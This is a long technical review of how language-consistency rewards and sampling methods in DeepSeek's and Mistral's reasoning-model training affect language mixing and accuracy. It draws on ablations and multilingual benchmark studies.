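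The loss in performance is harder to judge, because DeepSeek shows the results only as curves, one per setting, without error ranges. The LiveCodeBench chart covers scores from 38% to 50%, so the loss must be less than 12 points, and the word "slight" suggests that it is much less. Retraining with a different random seed might produce a gap of similar size. The AIME mathematics test has so few problems that a small loss could easily go unnoticed.

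DeepSeek doesn't explain why programming suffered and mathematics didn't. The difference could be chance, or it could come from how the reward counts words. If quoted code counts as foreign words in a Chinese trace, the reward would discourage the model from drafting code before it answers, which would hurt programming most. Testing this would require the counting rule, which DeepSeek hasn't published.

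The result may also not carry over to R1. R1 has 671 billion parameters, almost a hundred times as many as the test model. More importantly, the test model had learned to reason by imitating the output of a system that DeepSeek had already trained with the language reward. The experiment measures how much performance such a model loses when it is kept to one language. It doesn't test whether a model that had never learned to separate its languages, such as R1-Zero, might have found a better way of reasoning by mixing them.

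With those limits, the small loss is evidence against 1a3orn's first explanation, that the model develops an efficient private language. It fits better with the view that language mixing is an accident of training. But 5,000 steps is about half the length of R1-Zero's training, and a useful private language might take longer to develop.

DeepSeek gives even less evidence for its claim about readability. The experiment measures the share of words in the target language, and DeepSeek reports no test in which people read the two models' traces.

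### Questions in other languages

DeepSeek lists language mixing among R1's remaining limitations. When a question is in neither Chinese nor English, R1 may write both its reasoning and its answer in English.

The reward's design helps explain why it might not solve this problem. Suppose a question is in Thai, the target language is Thai and all 16 responses reason in English. Every trace scores close to 0 for language, so that score hardly distinguishes between them and training has no Thai reasoning to reinforce. If one response uses Thai but gets the answer wrong, it earns 0 + 1 + 1 = 2.00, the same as a correct response that reasons in English (1 + 1 + 0). The model is better at reasoning in English, so over many questions its English responses will tend to earn more.

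A model can therefore have a high average score but still give some users poor results. If most training questions are in English or Chinese, a model that ignores every other language still scores well overall.

### The reward in V3.2

The main report on the next model, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), shows that DeepSeek considered the reward worth keeping. V3.2 began as a set of specialist models, each trained in a field such as mathematics, programming or web search. DeepSeek used their output to fine-tune a single model and then gave that model a final round of reinforcement learning on all kinds of task at once. For reasoning and agent tasks in this final round, it combined a reward for the outcome, a penalty for length and the language-consistency reward. (In agent tasks, the model works through many steps with tools such as a search engine or a code editor.)

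For general questions, DeepSeek instead used a language model to grade each response against criteria written for that question. DeepSeek doesn't list a language reward for these questions, although the criteria could mention language. For R1, it had applied the language reward to general questions as well.

The length penalty removes one weakness of R1's formula because it penalizes padding a trace with extra English. But it could also create a new incentive to switch languages. If a phrase takes fewer tokens in Chinese than in English, the Chinese version incurs a smaller length penalty, and only the language reward favors English. Clipped English shorthand would satisfy both the length penalty and the language reward.

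In V3.2, DeepSeek also stopped dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, so each advantage is now the reward minus the group's mean. If the rewards were the same size as before, responses A to D in the table would have advantages of 0.12, 0.10, 0.04 and −0.26. With the purer scores of 0.998, 0.996, 0.990 and 0.960, the advantages would be ten times smaller. By comparison, one wrong answer among four otherwise identical responses has an advantage of −0.75. Small language differences now have a small effect, which shrinks as the traces become cleaner.

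Leaving out the division by the standard deviation does not remove every conflict with correctness, because it doesn't change whether an advantage is positive or negative. In the group where response D was correct but slightly discouraged, its advantage would still be negative, at −0.035 instead of −0.09.

The reduced signal could also be too weak to be effective. Liu and colleagues tested GRPO without the division over five runs of a tool-use experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model became as good at choosing the right tool calls as with ordinary GRPO, but it never reliably learned the required format. A format reward, like a language reward, is secondary to getting the task right, but the comparison is loose because the format reward was pass-or-fail and the model was much smaller than V3.2.

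DeepSeek also found that in some fields, including mathematics, training could work better with a weak penalty for moving away from the reference model, or with no penalty. This penalty was a weak constraint even in R1-Zero. Where DeepSeek reduces it further, the model's language depends more on the other safeguards.

### Keeping stray words out of the samples

As a second safeguard in V3.2, DeepSeek tried to prevent the model from picking very unlikely words while writing a trace. After the trace is written, the language reward lowers its score if it mixes languages.

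Rare slips are a problem because reasoning traces are so long. Suppose the model has a 0.05% chance of producing a stray word from another language at each token. A trace of 10,000 tokens would contain 5 stray words on average, and the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9995^10,000, or about 99%. Yet the language score would be about 0.9995, so the slips would lower the reward by only 0.0005 points. A correct answer adds far more, so GRPO would still reinforce the stray words in a successful trace.

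The remedy starts with top-p sampling, a common way of choosing the next token. Suppose the model is halfway through an English sentence and gives "so" a probability of 60% and "then" 36%. The remaining 4% is spread over thousands of other tokens, some of them Chinese. With p set to 0.95, the sampler keeps the most likely tokens, in order, until their total probability reaches at least 95%. Here it keeps only "so" and "then", which total 96%, and scales them up to 62.5% and 37.5%. The model can't produce a stray Chinese word at this point, so GRPO can't reinforce one.

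Top-p sampling causes a problem in training when it is used alone. Before each update, GRPO measures how far the model has moved by dividing a token's probability under the model being trained by its probability under the copy that generated the response. In the example, the sampler chose "so" with a probability of 62.5%, but a training program that considers the whole vocabulary would compute 60%. The ratio is therefore 0.96, even though the model has not changed. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, this mismatch makes training unstable.

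DeepSeek's solution, the Keep Sampling Mask, is to record which tokens survived at each position and apply the same cut when computing probabilities for training. The model being trained then also gives "so" a probability of 60/96, or 62.5%, and the ratio is 1 until the model itself changes. At that position, the update directly shifts probability only between "so" and "then".

DeepSeek reports that top-p sampling with the mask "effectively preserves language consistency during RL training". Its description of the method includes no value for p, no curve like the ones for R1 and no comparison with the language reward switched off. V3.2 used both measures, so the published results don't show how much each contributed.

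Top-p sampling and the language-consistency reward probably prevent different kinds of mixing. Top-p sampling removes switches that the model was unlikely to make. A Chinese word with a 30% chance can still be sampled, and once the model has written it, further Chinese words become much more likely. The reward can discourage a switch that leads to a whole Chinese paragraph, because it lowers the language score substantially.

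DeepSeek had used a cruder version of the same idea for R1. In the second stage of reinforcement learning, it lowered the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 because higher temperatures made the output incoherent. The lower temperature makes a token with a probability of 0.05% about 25 times rarer relative to one with a probability of 90%, but some of these rare tokens would still appear in traces of 10,000 tokens. *CWM* dealt with rare tokens later in the process, by discarding any response that contained one. Top-p sampling avoids generating most of them, so the rest of the response remains available for training.

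Top-p sampling removes unlikely tokens whether they are useless or the start of an unusual but productive idea. DeepSeek hasn't reported whether this makes such ideas rarer.

### DeepSeek's models in 2026

It is unclear whether DeepSeek still uses either safeguard. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its June report, describes specialist models that DeepSeek again fine-tuned and then trained with GRPO. The account of this training mentions neither a language-consistency reward nor the sampling mask. DeepSeek may have kept both without saying so, since it says that the process largely follows V3.2's and refers to "reward signals" for each field without listing them all.

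For V4, DeepSeek replaced the final round of mixed reinforcement learning, where V3.2 had used the language reward, with on-policy distillation. In this method, the new model (the student) writes a response to a question, and a specialist model (the teacher) gives its probabilities for every possible next token at each position in that response. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. DeepSeek used more than ten teachers, each for its own field.

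This could keep a model in one language without any reward for doing so. DeepSeek minimizes a quantity called the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, in which each possible token contributes

p_student × ln(p_student / p_teacher)

If the student gives a Chinese word a 1% chance in the middle of an English sentence and the teacher gives it 0.01%, the word contributes about 0.046. Swapping the two percentages makes its contribution a hundred times smaller. Training therefore acts strongly against habits that the teacher doesn't share. The correction also applies at the point where the student might switch languages, whereas GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage.

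If the mathematics specialist mixes languages, the student it teaches will learn to mix them on mathematics questions. DeepSeek would therefore still need to keep each specialist's language consistent, and a language reward would be most useful during the specialists' reinforcement learning.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) reports no new training algorithms beyond DeepSeek's established practice and uses more than 40 teachers in the last stage. It again mentions no language reward. Its length penalty grows with the number of reasoning tokens up to a fixed cap. Users can set the model's effort from 1 to 100, and during training the penalty per token is highest at the low settings, so low-effort traces are under the most pressure to be short. It would be useful to know whether they contain more shorthand or language switching. DeepSeek's main benchmark tables for the two models cover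 accuracy but not language consistency.

Users' impressions offer only a hint. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of recurring habits in chatbots' prose, cites a September discussion on the Chinese forum V2EX. The person who started it criticized V4.1-Flash for coined expressions, unusual syntax and convoluted prose, but praised its work on several technical tasks. Some replies agreed and others defended the model. The complaint is about the model's writing in general, not mixed languages, and includes no measurement of its reasoning traces.

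## English–Chinese experiments: does mixing languages help a model reason?

In DeepSeek's ablation, a small model trained to keep to one language scored slightly lower on programming. If switching languages helps a model reason, suppressing it does real harm, which could be greater in a stronger model, but if switching is only a by-product of rewarding answers, suppressing it should do almost no harm. Several groups have tested this more directly, many of them with English and Chinese, and their main results contradict each other. Differences in which language the model had to use, and whether it had been trained to use it, explain much of the contradiction.

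### How switching spreads during training

*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* ranks model types by how often they switch languages in answers to MATH500, and reinforcement-learned models switch most. Formulas and terms such as "sin" don't count as either language. On the Chinese version, the pretrained model Qwen2.5-32B switched at least once on 14.8% of problems, and the version with supervised fine-tuning and preference training did so on 8.8%. QwQ-32B-Preview, an Alibaba reasoning model from the same family that had outcome-based reinforcement learning, switched on 77.4%, with an average of about seven switches per problem. On the English version it switched on only 0.6% of problems, so its mixing is nearly always English appearing in a Chinese trace.

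DeepSeek's R1, trained with the language-consistency reward, switched languages on 27.1% of the Chinese problems, while R1-Zero, trained without it, switched on only 10.9%. But R1-Zero wrote a larger share of its tokens in the other language (0.82% against 0.38%), so its switches were rarer but longer. The reward counts words rather than switches, and by that measure R1 is more consistent. The test also used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely token, so it missed the unlikely switches that ordinary sampling produces.

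To track how mixing developed, the researchers had successive checkpoints of Tina-Open-RS1, a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled R1 model with further GRPO training, answer English problems from MATH500. The share of mixed responses rose from 25% at the start to 66% after 400 steps and 100% after 1,800. At the first four checkpoints, mixed responses scored higher than single-language ones (0.52 against 0.39 at step 400, for example), so GRPO would have reinforced them. At step 1,200, single-language responses scored higher, 0.61 to 0.56, yet mixing kept spreading. All the published shares are multiples of 1/64, which suggests that there were 64 responses per checkpoint and only nine single-language ones at step 1,200, too few to draw a conclusion from. Mixing could also have spread as a by-product of GRPO without improving the answers.

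### Blocking the second language

The same researchers then blocked language switches by setting the probability of everything in the banned language to zero before QwQ-32B-Preview chose each token. In one Chinese trace, the model used the English word "undefined" for a division by zero. "Undefined" is a single token, while the two Chinese equivalents take two tokens each and are more ambiguous. With English banned, the model has to use one of them.

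The model solved 90.6% of the Chinese MATH500 problems when its language was unrestricted. Restricting it to Chinese lowered accuracy by 5.6 points, which is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0017). But the same restriction raised accuracy on Gaokao Cloze, 118 fill-in-the-blank questions from the Chinese college entrance exam. The researchers' explanation is that the model is better at these questions in Chinese, because its pretraining data would have contained them mostly in Chinese, but it switches into English anyway. If they are right, the experiment mainly measures which language suits the material, and is weaker evidence that alternating between two languages itself helps.

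*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* found a similar result in a broader test. It used logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is who. The researchers translated the puzzles into five more languages and gave them to three distilled R1 models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. They restricted which scripts the models could use, rather than which languages, because English and French share many tokens while Latin letters and Chinese characters never overlap. The table gives the three models' average accuracy in percent.

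| Language of the puzzle | No restriction | Own script only | Latin script only | Chinese characters only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83 | 82 | 82 | 57 |
| French | 70 | 71 | 71 | 51 |
| Chinese | 66 | 65 | 56 | 65 |
| Japanese | 32 | 33 | 53 | 31 |
| Arabic | 31 | 29 | 45 | 41 |
| Hindi | 35 | 5 | 59 | 39 |

Keeping Chinese traces in Chinese characters lowered accuracy by one point here, compared with 5.6 in the QwQ test, and one of the three models gained two points. The drop for English was also about one point. Forcing the models to reason in Hindi's own script nearly eliminated their accuracy, while forcing them to use Latin script raised it by 24 points. At least with these models, requiring every trace to match the question's language would barely reduce accuracy for English speakers but would eliminate most of it for Hindi speakers.

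If alternating between scripts were useful in itself, a model allowed both Latin and Chinese characters should beat one confined to the better of the two. Its average advantage was no more than a point in any of the six languages. The only combination that stands out is Arabic script with Chinese characters on Arabic puzzles, which averaged 50%, but one model's score of 81% raised that average considerably. The French results are also less informative, because a ban on other scripts can't stop a French trace from switching to English, which also uses Latin script.

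### Predicting which switches help

An average over all switches could hide beneficial and harmful ones that cancel out. To separate them, *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* had QwQ-32B-Preview finish its response twice from the same point, once with a switch and once without. The model made most of the switches itself, and the researchers forced others at points where both languages were likely. A switch counted as beneficial if only the version with it reached the right answer, and as harmful if only the version without it did.

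Of the 2,144 switches in the MATH500 test portion, 79% made no difference to whether the answer was right, 11% were beneficial and 10% were harmful. One would expect roughly this balance of benefit and harm if each switch were just a random change to a long chain of reasoning. A useful control would be to swap a word for a synonym in the same language and count how often that changes the answer. Without this control, it is hard to know how many of the "beneficial" switches helped because of the change in language.

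The researchers next trained a probe, a small neural network that uses the model's internal activations to predict whether a language switch at that point would help, harm or have no effect. During decoding, the probe blocked switches it predicted would harm and forced ones it predicted would help. Over five random splits of the data, accuracy rose by 1.62 points on MATH500 (standard deviation 1.01) and 2.92 points on Gaokao Cloze (standard deviation 2.12).

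The larger gain, 2.92 points on Gaokao Cloze, amounts to less than one extra problem per test, because each test portion held only a fifth of the problems, or about 24. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a probe trained on Gaokao Cloze added one correct answer and a probe trained on MATH500 added none. Two thirds of the interventions on Gaokao Cloze favoured English, so the probe wasn't simply learning to stay in Chinese. Still, some of its choices are hard to connect with mathematics. In one trace, it replaced the Chinese word for "elegant" with the English one, which the researchers explain as a way to avoid sounding immodest in Chinese.

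The researchers conclude that mixing is a "deliberate strategy" for complex reasoning. The probe results support the weaker claim that a few switches may matter and that the model isn't especially good at choosing when to switch.

### Mixed traces that score lower

The best-known opposing result comes from *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025). They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning on fewer than 5,000 English knights-and-knaves puzzles, rewarding correct answers and proper format. They then compared the model's responses by the words used and found that those with certain Chinese words had generally earned lower rewards for their answers. Xie and colleagues concluded that language mixing "significantly decreases reasoning ability" and called for a language-consistency penalty.

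Xie and colleagues' own word counts are a good reason to doubt that Chinese words harm the model's reasoning. Responses with "re-evaluate" scored much higher than average and responses with "reevaluate" scored lower, though a hyphen can't improve reasoning ("reevaluate" was very rare, so its score may be a fluke). "Recheck" also went with low scores, which Xie and colleagues explain as a sign that the model was unsure of its answer. Chinese words could also be a sign of uncertainty. They became more frequent over the first 1,800 training steps, which is strange if they did serious harm, since training rewarded correct answers throughout. Xie and colleagues suggest that some Chinese tokens might even put the network into a state that helps it reason.

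Difficulty is the obvious suspect, because models mix more on harder problems. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* measured this on puzzles with two to eight islanders, which gives seven levels of difficulty, and on 18 exam subjects in 15 languages. A program identified the language of each line in a trace. The researchers averaged the results over all the traces and took the entropy

H = −Σ p_k log p_k

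where p_k is the share of lines in language k. H is 0 if everything is in one language, and it grows as the lines spread more evenly over more languages. For the 70-billion-parameter distilled model, it rose from 0.11 in elementary mathematics to 0.32 in high-school mathematics and 0.39 in college mathematics.

H has two limitations as a measure. It is 0 if a model reasons about every Hindi question entirely in English. It is high if a model reasons about half of the French questions purely in French and the other half purely in English, even though no trace switches languages. But H rises with difficulty in most of the models and languages tested, which is enough to make a simple comparison of mixed and unmixed responses misleading.

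Suppose, for example, that a model writes 1,000 responses to easy puzzles and 1,000 to hard ones, and that mixing languages really helps at both levels.

| Puzzles | Mixed responses correct | Single-language responses correct |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95 of 100 (95%) | 810 of 900 (90%) |
| Hard | 250 of 500 (50%) | 200 of 500 (40%) |
| All | 345 of 600 (57.5%) | 1,010 of 1,400 (72.1%) |

Mixed-language responses do better on both easy and hard puzzles, yet they look almost 15 points worse overall because most of them are attempts at hard puzzles. The comparison in *Logic-RL* could have been misleading for the same reason.

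Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, tried to remove the distortion by controlling statistically for question difficulty, overall model strength and language. In about 7,000 traces from 17 models, the density of switching (how often the next word is in a different language) was not significantly linked to accuracy. They then collected 80,532 responses from three models and 120 fine-tuned versions of them, in seven languages including Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba. In these responses, denser switching was associated with wrong answers. However, the odds of a correct answer were nearly twice as high for traces mainly in English as for traces mainly in the question's language.

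In both sets of traces, switches that used the right word for the meaning were also associated with correct answers, but fluent-sounding switches were not. These are correlations, and the larger set contains no Chinese. But they suggest that English can help, while constant switching doesn't, because the benefit comes from doing most of the reasoning in a language the model handles well.

### Training on mixed traces

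A Korean study is closer to what a developer would want to know because it changes the training. In *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a larger model write traces in English that kept names, quotations and key terms in Korean. They kept only traces in which Korean characters made up 5% to 20% of the text. They then fine-tuned separate copies of two models on these mixed traces, on English-only traces and on Korean-only traces. All the questions were in Korean. The averages below cover three benchmarks, one each on Korean language and culture, mathematics, and general exam knowledge.

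| Traces used for fine-tuning | Gemma-3-4B | Kanana-1.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 50.2 | 63.6 |
| Korean only | 36.2 | 50.8 |
| Mixed | 54.6 | 65.5 |

The mixed traces did best in both models, but their lead over the English traces was small compared with the gap between English and Korean. For Kanana, almost all of the advantage over English came from the culture benchmark (74.6 against 66.2). On mathematics, the mixed version scored 3.1 points lower than the English one. Son and colleagues observe that a model reasoning in English often mistranslates a Korean prompt and then drifts off topic. Keeping the original terms may simply prevent misreadings, which would help with questions about Korean customs but hardly at all with equations.

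Traces written separately in different styles can differ in quality as well as language, which is a problem for the comparison. Kwon, Jang and colleagues (2026) removed most of this problem in *Isolating the Language Shell*. They took English solutions to about 7,200 school mathematics problems, all with correct answers, and had another model translate each solution fully or partly into Korean, Chinese or German. The steps, equations and conclusions stayed the same. They then fine-tuned separate copies of two pretrained 4-billion-parameter models, one Qwen and one Google Gemma, on each version.

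On the harder of two sets of Chinese test problems, the Qwen model scored 44.4% after training on English traces, 44.4% after mixed traces and 35.2% after Chinese ones. On the Korean set, the scores were 35.2%, 40.8% and 25.6%. Gemma showed no clear differences. Only five of the 36 pairwise comparisons across both models, three languages and two difficulty levels were statistically clear. All five were for Qwen, and in each the fully translated traces did worse. About two would be expected by chance, so the result is only suggestive. The original English traces also came from a Qwen model, which may have made them easier for another Qwen model to learn from.

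On the harder problems, the models trained on mixed traces reasoned almost entirely in English, with only 1% to 2% of their prose in Korean, Chinese or German. Switching languages while solving a problem therefore can't explain much of their lead over the models trained on translated traces.

### Blocking a switch and training a model not to switch

None of the decoding experiments measures how much a language-consistency reward reduces performance. QwQ-32B-Preview had learned during reinforcement learning to switch into English at certain points. The mask blocked those switches during decoding, without any training to help the model continue without them. After a blocked switch, the model has to continue from text it would rarely have written unconstrained, and its next steps may be worse for that reason alone. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* acknowledges that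 hard constraints may lower performance in this way. The 5.6-point loss on MATH500 combines the effect of that disruption with the loss of whatever the English words were contributing.

A reward during training lets the model adapt. Over thousands of steps, GRPO can reinforce the Chinese traces that succeed, so the model can learn to do in Chinese what it would otherwise have done in English. The drop could then be much smaller than 5.6 points. It could also be larger, because a model kept in a weaker language throughout training may never learn some of the methods it would have learned in a stronger one.

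*Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of keeping a model to the language of the question, using five languages that included French, Korean and Thai. The first steered a finished Qwen3-8B by starting its trace with "Okay" in the question's language. The second trained the corresponding pretrained model by reinforcement learning, with a small bonus for answering in the right language, and compared it with the same training without the bonus. On a mathematics exam, steering lowered average accuracy by 8.1 points and the bonus lowered it by 4.1. On a harder set that included competition problems, steering raised accuracy by 0.8 points and the bonus lowered it by 8.2. The finished model and the trained ones had different histories, so the sizes aren't strictly comparable. But using the steering results to predict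 the bonus's effect would have overestimated the loss in accuracy on the exam and missed the loss on the harder set.

DeepSeek's ablation is still the closest thing to a direct measurement for English and Chinese. None of these three 2026 studies repeats it or the masking test on QwQ-32B-Preview. A proper replication would start from a pretrained model instead of a distilled one, run the reinforcement learning several times under each condition, and score English and Chinese questions separately.

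## Magistral: a pass-or-fail language reward

The small language bonus that Wang and colleagues tested comes from Magistral, a pair of reasoning models that the French company Mistral AI released in June 2025. Magistral Medium is the larger model, and Magistral Small has 24 billion parameters and can be downloaded by anyone. R1's reward rises with the share of words in the target language, while Mistral's is pass or fail and counts for much less than a correct answer.

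Mistral wanted the bonus because responses in early runs without a language constraint often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. Its technical report, *Magistral* (2025), calls these responses coherent but "undesirable from a user perspective". DeepSeek had a more serious complaint about R1-Zero, whose traces it found hard to read as well as mixed in language.

In its launch announcement, *Magistral* (2025), Mistral AI promises customers in law, finance and health care that they can trace every conclusion back through its logical steps. A language check can't establish that, because a trace written in one language may still be unreadable or unfaithful.

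### How the bonus works

Mistral translated 10% of its English training problems into French, Spanish, Italian, German, Chinese and Russian. To score a response, a program removes code blocks and LaTeX (notation for typesetting formulas) from the problem, the trace and the answer, then runs fastText, a small language classifier, on each. If all three get the same label, the response earns a language reward of 0.1.

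Because formulas and code are removed, they can't lower the language score, as they might under DeepSeek's word count. Removing code also leaves English comments inside a code block unchecked.

A response must first meet the format rules, such as having exactly one pair of reasoning tags. If it breaks them, it scores 0 and Mistral doesn't grade it further. Otherwise the rewards add up as follows.

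| Response | Format | Correctness | Language | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, labels match | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Correct, labels differ | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Wrong, labels match | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Wrong, labels differ | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

Mistral also subtracts up to 0.1 from responses that come close to the maximum length, which is enough to cancel the language bonus.

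A correct answer with a mixed trace therefore scores 1.0, five times as much as a wrong answer in a consistent language. This makes it much harder for the language reward to work against correctness. In an earlier example, DeepSeek's reward slightly discouraged a correct but mixed response in a group with two correct English responses and one wrong one. With Mistral's rewards, the four totals are 1.1, 1.1, 1.0 and 0.2. The mixed response is 0.15 above the mean of 0.85, so training encourages it. In a group of 16 where one correct response fails the language check and all the others pass, training discourages that response only if at most one of the others is wrong.

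The bonus can work only if the model already writes in the right language sometimes. Mistral's system prompt helps by telling the model to write its thoughts and summary in the language of the task. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (Jinnai, 2026) describes a case where a language reward had little to reinforce. Jinnai briefly fine-tuned Qwen-3-8B on Japanese traces, then trained it with a reward that included a component for reasoning in Japanese. Only 6 of 192 traces contained any Japanese after 4,000 steps, and still only 6 did after 15,000. A version of the model with extra pretraining on Japanese text reached 100% within a few hundred steps.

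### Groups that differ only in language

Suppose all 16 responses to a question are correct but one fails the language check, so fifteen score 1.1 and one scores 1.0. Whether this group still trains the model depends on how Mistral filters its data. The formula in the report keeps any group in which at least two rewards differ, so it would keep this one. But Mistral also writes that it leaves out groups whose responses are all correct or all wrong because they have zero advantage, which would be true if correctness were the only reward. If Mistral's code filters by correctness alone, this group is dropped and the language bonus has no effect on it.

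Even if the group stays in, the effect is small. Mistral subtracts the group's mean from each reward but doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. The response that fails the check has an advantage of −0.094, and each of the others has +0.006. If that response had given a wrong answer instead of mixing languages, its advantage would have been −0.844, nine times as large. Mistral then rescales all the advantages in a minibatch (in the final training, a batch of thousands of responses) by the same factor, which leaves that ratio unchanged. Under R1's version of GRPO, the mixed-language response in the same group would have an advantage of about −3.9, however small the difference in language.

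Mistral compared this method with dividing by each group's standard deviation and with no rescaling, and found no significant difference in benchmark scores or response length. Mistral doesn't report whether the choice affected language consistency, where it could matter more.

When all 16 responses in a group are correct and pass the language check, they all score 1.1, so the group provides no training signal. *Reinforcement Learning for Data-Efficient Code-Switched ASR* (2026), a paper on speech recognition, similarly notes that its 0.05 bonus for transcripts without characters from unrelated scripts affects the advantage only when some responses in a group earn it and others don't.

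Mistral also removed the penalty for diverging from a reference model, because the model diverged substantially even with the penalty, and keeping a copy of the reference model used extra computing power. The language bonus and the system prompt are therefore the main remaining safeguards against the model switching languages.

### A threshold or a running score

A language identifier such as fastText picks the most likely language for a whole text. An English trace with 60 Chinese words out of 600 would probably still be labeled "English" and earn the full bonus, whereas R1's reward would give it 0.90. Mistral's reward therefore does little to train the model to remove the last Chinese words, but it also doesn't penalize a foreign surname or a borrowed technical term.

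A threshold also doesn't reward partial progress. If a model answering French questions goes from 10% French to 40%, its traces probably still count as English and get no reward. R1's reward would rise with each additional French word, so training could reinforce small improvements much earlier.

Researchers use finer measurements to detect language switches within a trace. *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (2025) applies fastText to overlapping 100-character windows, so it can find several languages in a single reasoning step. A single label for the whole trace misses these switches, so *AdaMame* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2026) measures consistency by line and by word and takes the harmonic mean, which is low if either figure is low.

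A single language label can miss extensive mixing within a trace. In an example from Wang and colleagues' paper, a trace answering a Thai question switches between Thai, English and Chinese, often within a sentence, yet the language detector langdetect classified it as Thai with a probability above 99.9999%. The trace came from a model trained with M-Thinker, the method of *Think Natively* (2025), which also rewards reasoning that resembles the model's own English traces. This encouraged traces that kept some English but were still classified as Thai. Wang and colleagues found the whole-response check largely effective when the Magistral-style bonus was used alone. On their harder set of mathematics problems, an average of 98% of reasoning steps were in the target language with the bonus, compared with 7% without it.

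The researchers also tried a threshold that rises during training. They first fine-tuned the model on English traces with 30% of the lines translated. In reinforcement learning, a correct response then earned an extra 0.1 if at least 10% of its steps were in the target language. Each time 90% of the correct, well-formatted responses met this requirement, the researchers raised it by 10 percentage points, up to 95%. With an 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the harder set averaged 38.3%, compared with 31.8% for the Magistral-style bonus and 40.0% for training without a language reward.

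Some of that improvement could come from the different fine-tuning data. To test the rising threshold itself, Wang and colleagues replaced it with a bonus proportional to the share of steps in the target language, again only for correct answers. The model switched to the target language faster, but it was less accurate at every stage of training than with the rising threshold, and only slightly better than with the Magistral-style bonus. They suggest that the proportional bonus pushed the model to change languages before it had learned to reason well in the new one. So a proportional bonus isn't clearly better than a fixed threshold, at least when a model has to move from English to another language. This experiment doesn't test which is better at keeping stray Chinese words out of an English trace.

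Mistral also compared partial credit with a pass-or-fail reward for programming, using a 24-billion-parameter model. Partial credit was the fraction of tests the model's code passed. Training with it was faster and discarded a third as much data, but after 250 steps the LiveCodeBench score was 2% lower. Mistral suspects this was because partial credit rewarded incorrect programs. That reasoning applies only loosely to language, because a trace that is 90% French is more useful to a French reader than one that is 60% French, whereas a program that passes 90% of its tests is still wrong.

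### What Mistral reports about the cost

Mistral says its changes were enough to make the model follow the user's language closely "while maintaining performance on reasoning tasks". It publishes no ablation to support this. It saw mixed-language responses when it trained without language constraints, but it doesn't give those runs' scores or measure how much mixing remained after the changes.

The closest evidence is a test of Magistral Medium on translated versions of AIME 2024, scored by the percentage of problems solved on a single attempt.

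| Language | Score |
|---|---|
| English | 73.6 |
| Spanish | 69.3 |
| French | 68.5 |
| German | 66.8 |
| Italian | 66.7 |
| Russian | 65.0 |
| Chinese | 63.7 |

The model scores 4.3 to 9.9 points lower in the other languages than in English, or about one to three of the 30 problems. Mistral reports that the model always reasoned and answered in the language of the question, and says this constraint may explain the gap.

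But Mistral says the base model, which had never trained with the language reward, shows a roughly similar drop, so the gap doesn't measure how much the reward lowers scores. The base model may be better at mathematics in English, or the translations may have made some problems harder. Measuring the reward's effect would require training a second copy of Magistral Medium without it and testing that copy on the same translated problems. The copy might reason in English about a Chinese question and score higher, or it might do no better.

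It is also unclear what Mistral means by a similar drop, because it doesn't publish the base model's scores in the other languages. Mistral Medium 3 scored only 26.8 on the English problems. A 9.9-point drop would be more than a third of that score, but it is about 13% of Magistral Medium's.

Wang and colleagues ran the missing comparison on much smaller models. Besides the losses already described for the 8-billion-parameter model, the bonus lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy by 6.8 points on the mathematics exam and 6.1 on the harder set. The 8-billion-parameter model also did worse on English questions, by 2.5 points on the exam and 6.3 on the harder set, so the losses weren't limited to the languages it had been pushed to use.

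These results make Mistral's claim harder to accept without evidence, but they don't refute it. Wang and colleagues translated all their reinforcement-learning problems, whereas Mistral translated a tenth of its own. Wang and colleagues also limited responses to 4,096 tokens during training, while Magistral Medium could generate many times that. If a solution takes more tokens in Thai than in English, a tight limit would make reasoning in Thai look worse than it is.

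### How far the habit extends

Mistral translated problems into only six languages but says the model could then reason in "arbitrary languages". In *Building Multilingual Bridges*, Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026) tested Magistral Small and found much more variation between languages than this claim suggests. They used language identifiers, mainly fastText, to count the traces written mostly in the language of the question. The table gives the percentages for school mathematics and for the hardest level of PolyMath, a set of more advanced problems.

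| Language of the question | School mathematics | Hardest PolyMath problems |
|---|---|---|
| German | 100.0 | 97.6 |
| Spanish | 96.8 | 93.5 |
| French | 95.2 | 77.6 |
| Russian | 97.5 | 49.6 |
| Chinese | 99.2 | 49.2 |
| Thai | 8.8 | 20.8 |
| Japanese | 6.7 | 22.4 |
| Arabic | 1.2 | 0.0 |

Mistral had translated training problems into the first five of these languages. The model nearly always used them on school mathematics, but on the hardest problems about half of the Russian and Chinese traces were mainly in another language. Results varied widely in the languages without translated problems. Czech, Greek and Serbian were above 95% on school mathematics and Portuguese was at 92.6% on the hardest problems, while Hindi was at zero. The figure for Arabic was low, although Mistral AI's announcement names it among the languages in which Magistral is "especially well-suited" to reason.

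But the announcement illustrates that claim with Magistral Medium, while Mofakhami and colleagues tested only Magistral Small. Mistral trained the smaller model partly on responses to public sets of prompts, and doesn't say whether it translated any of them. If most were in English, that could have weakened the habit.

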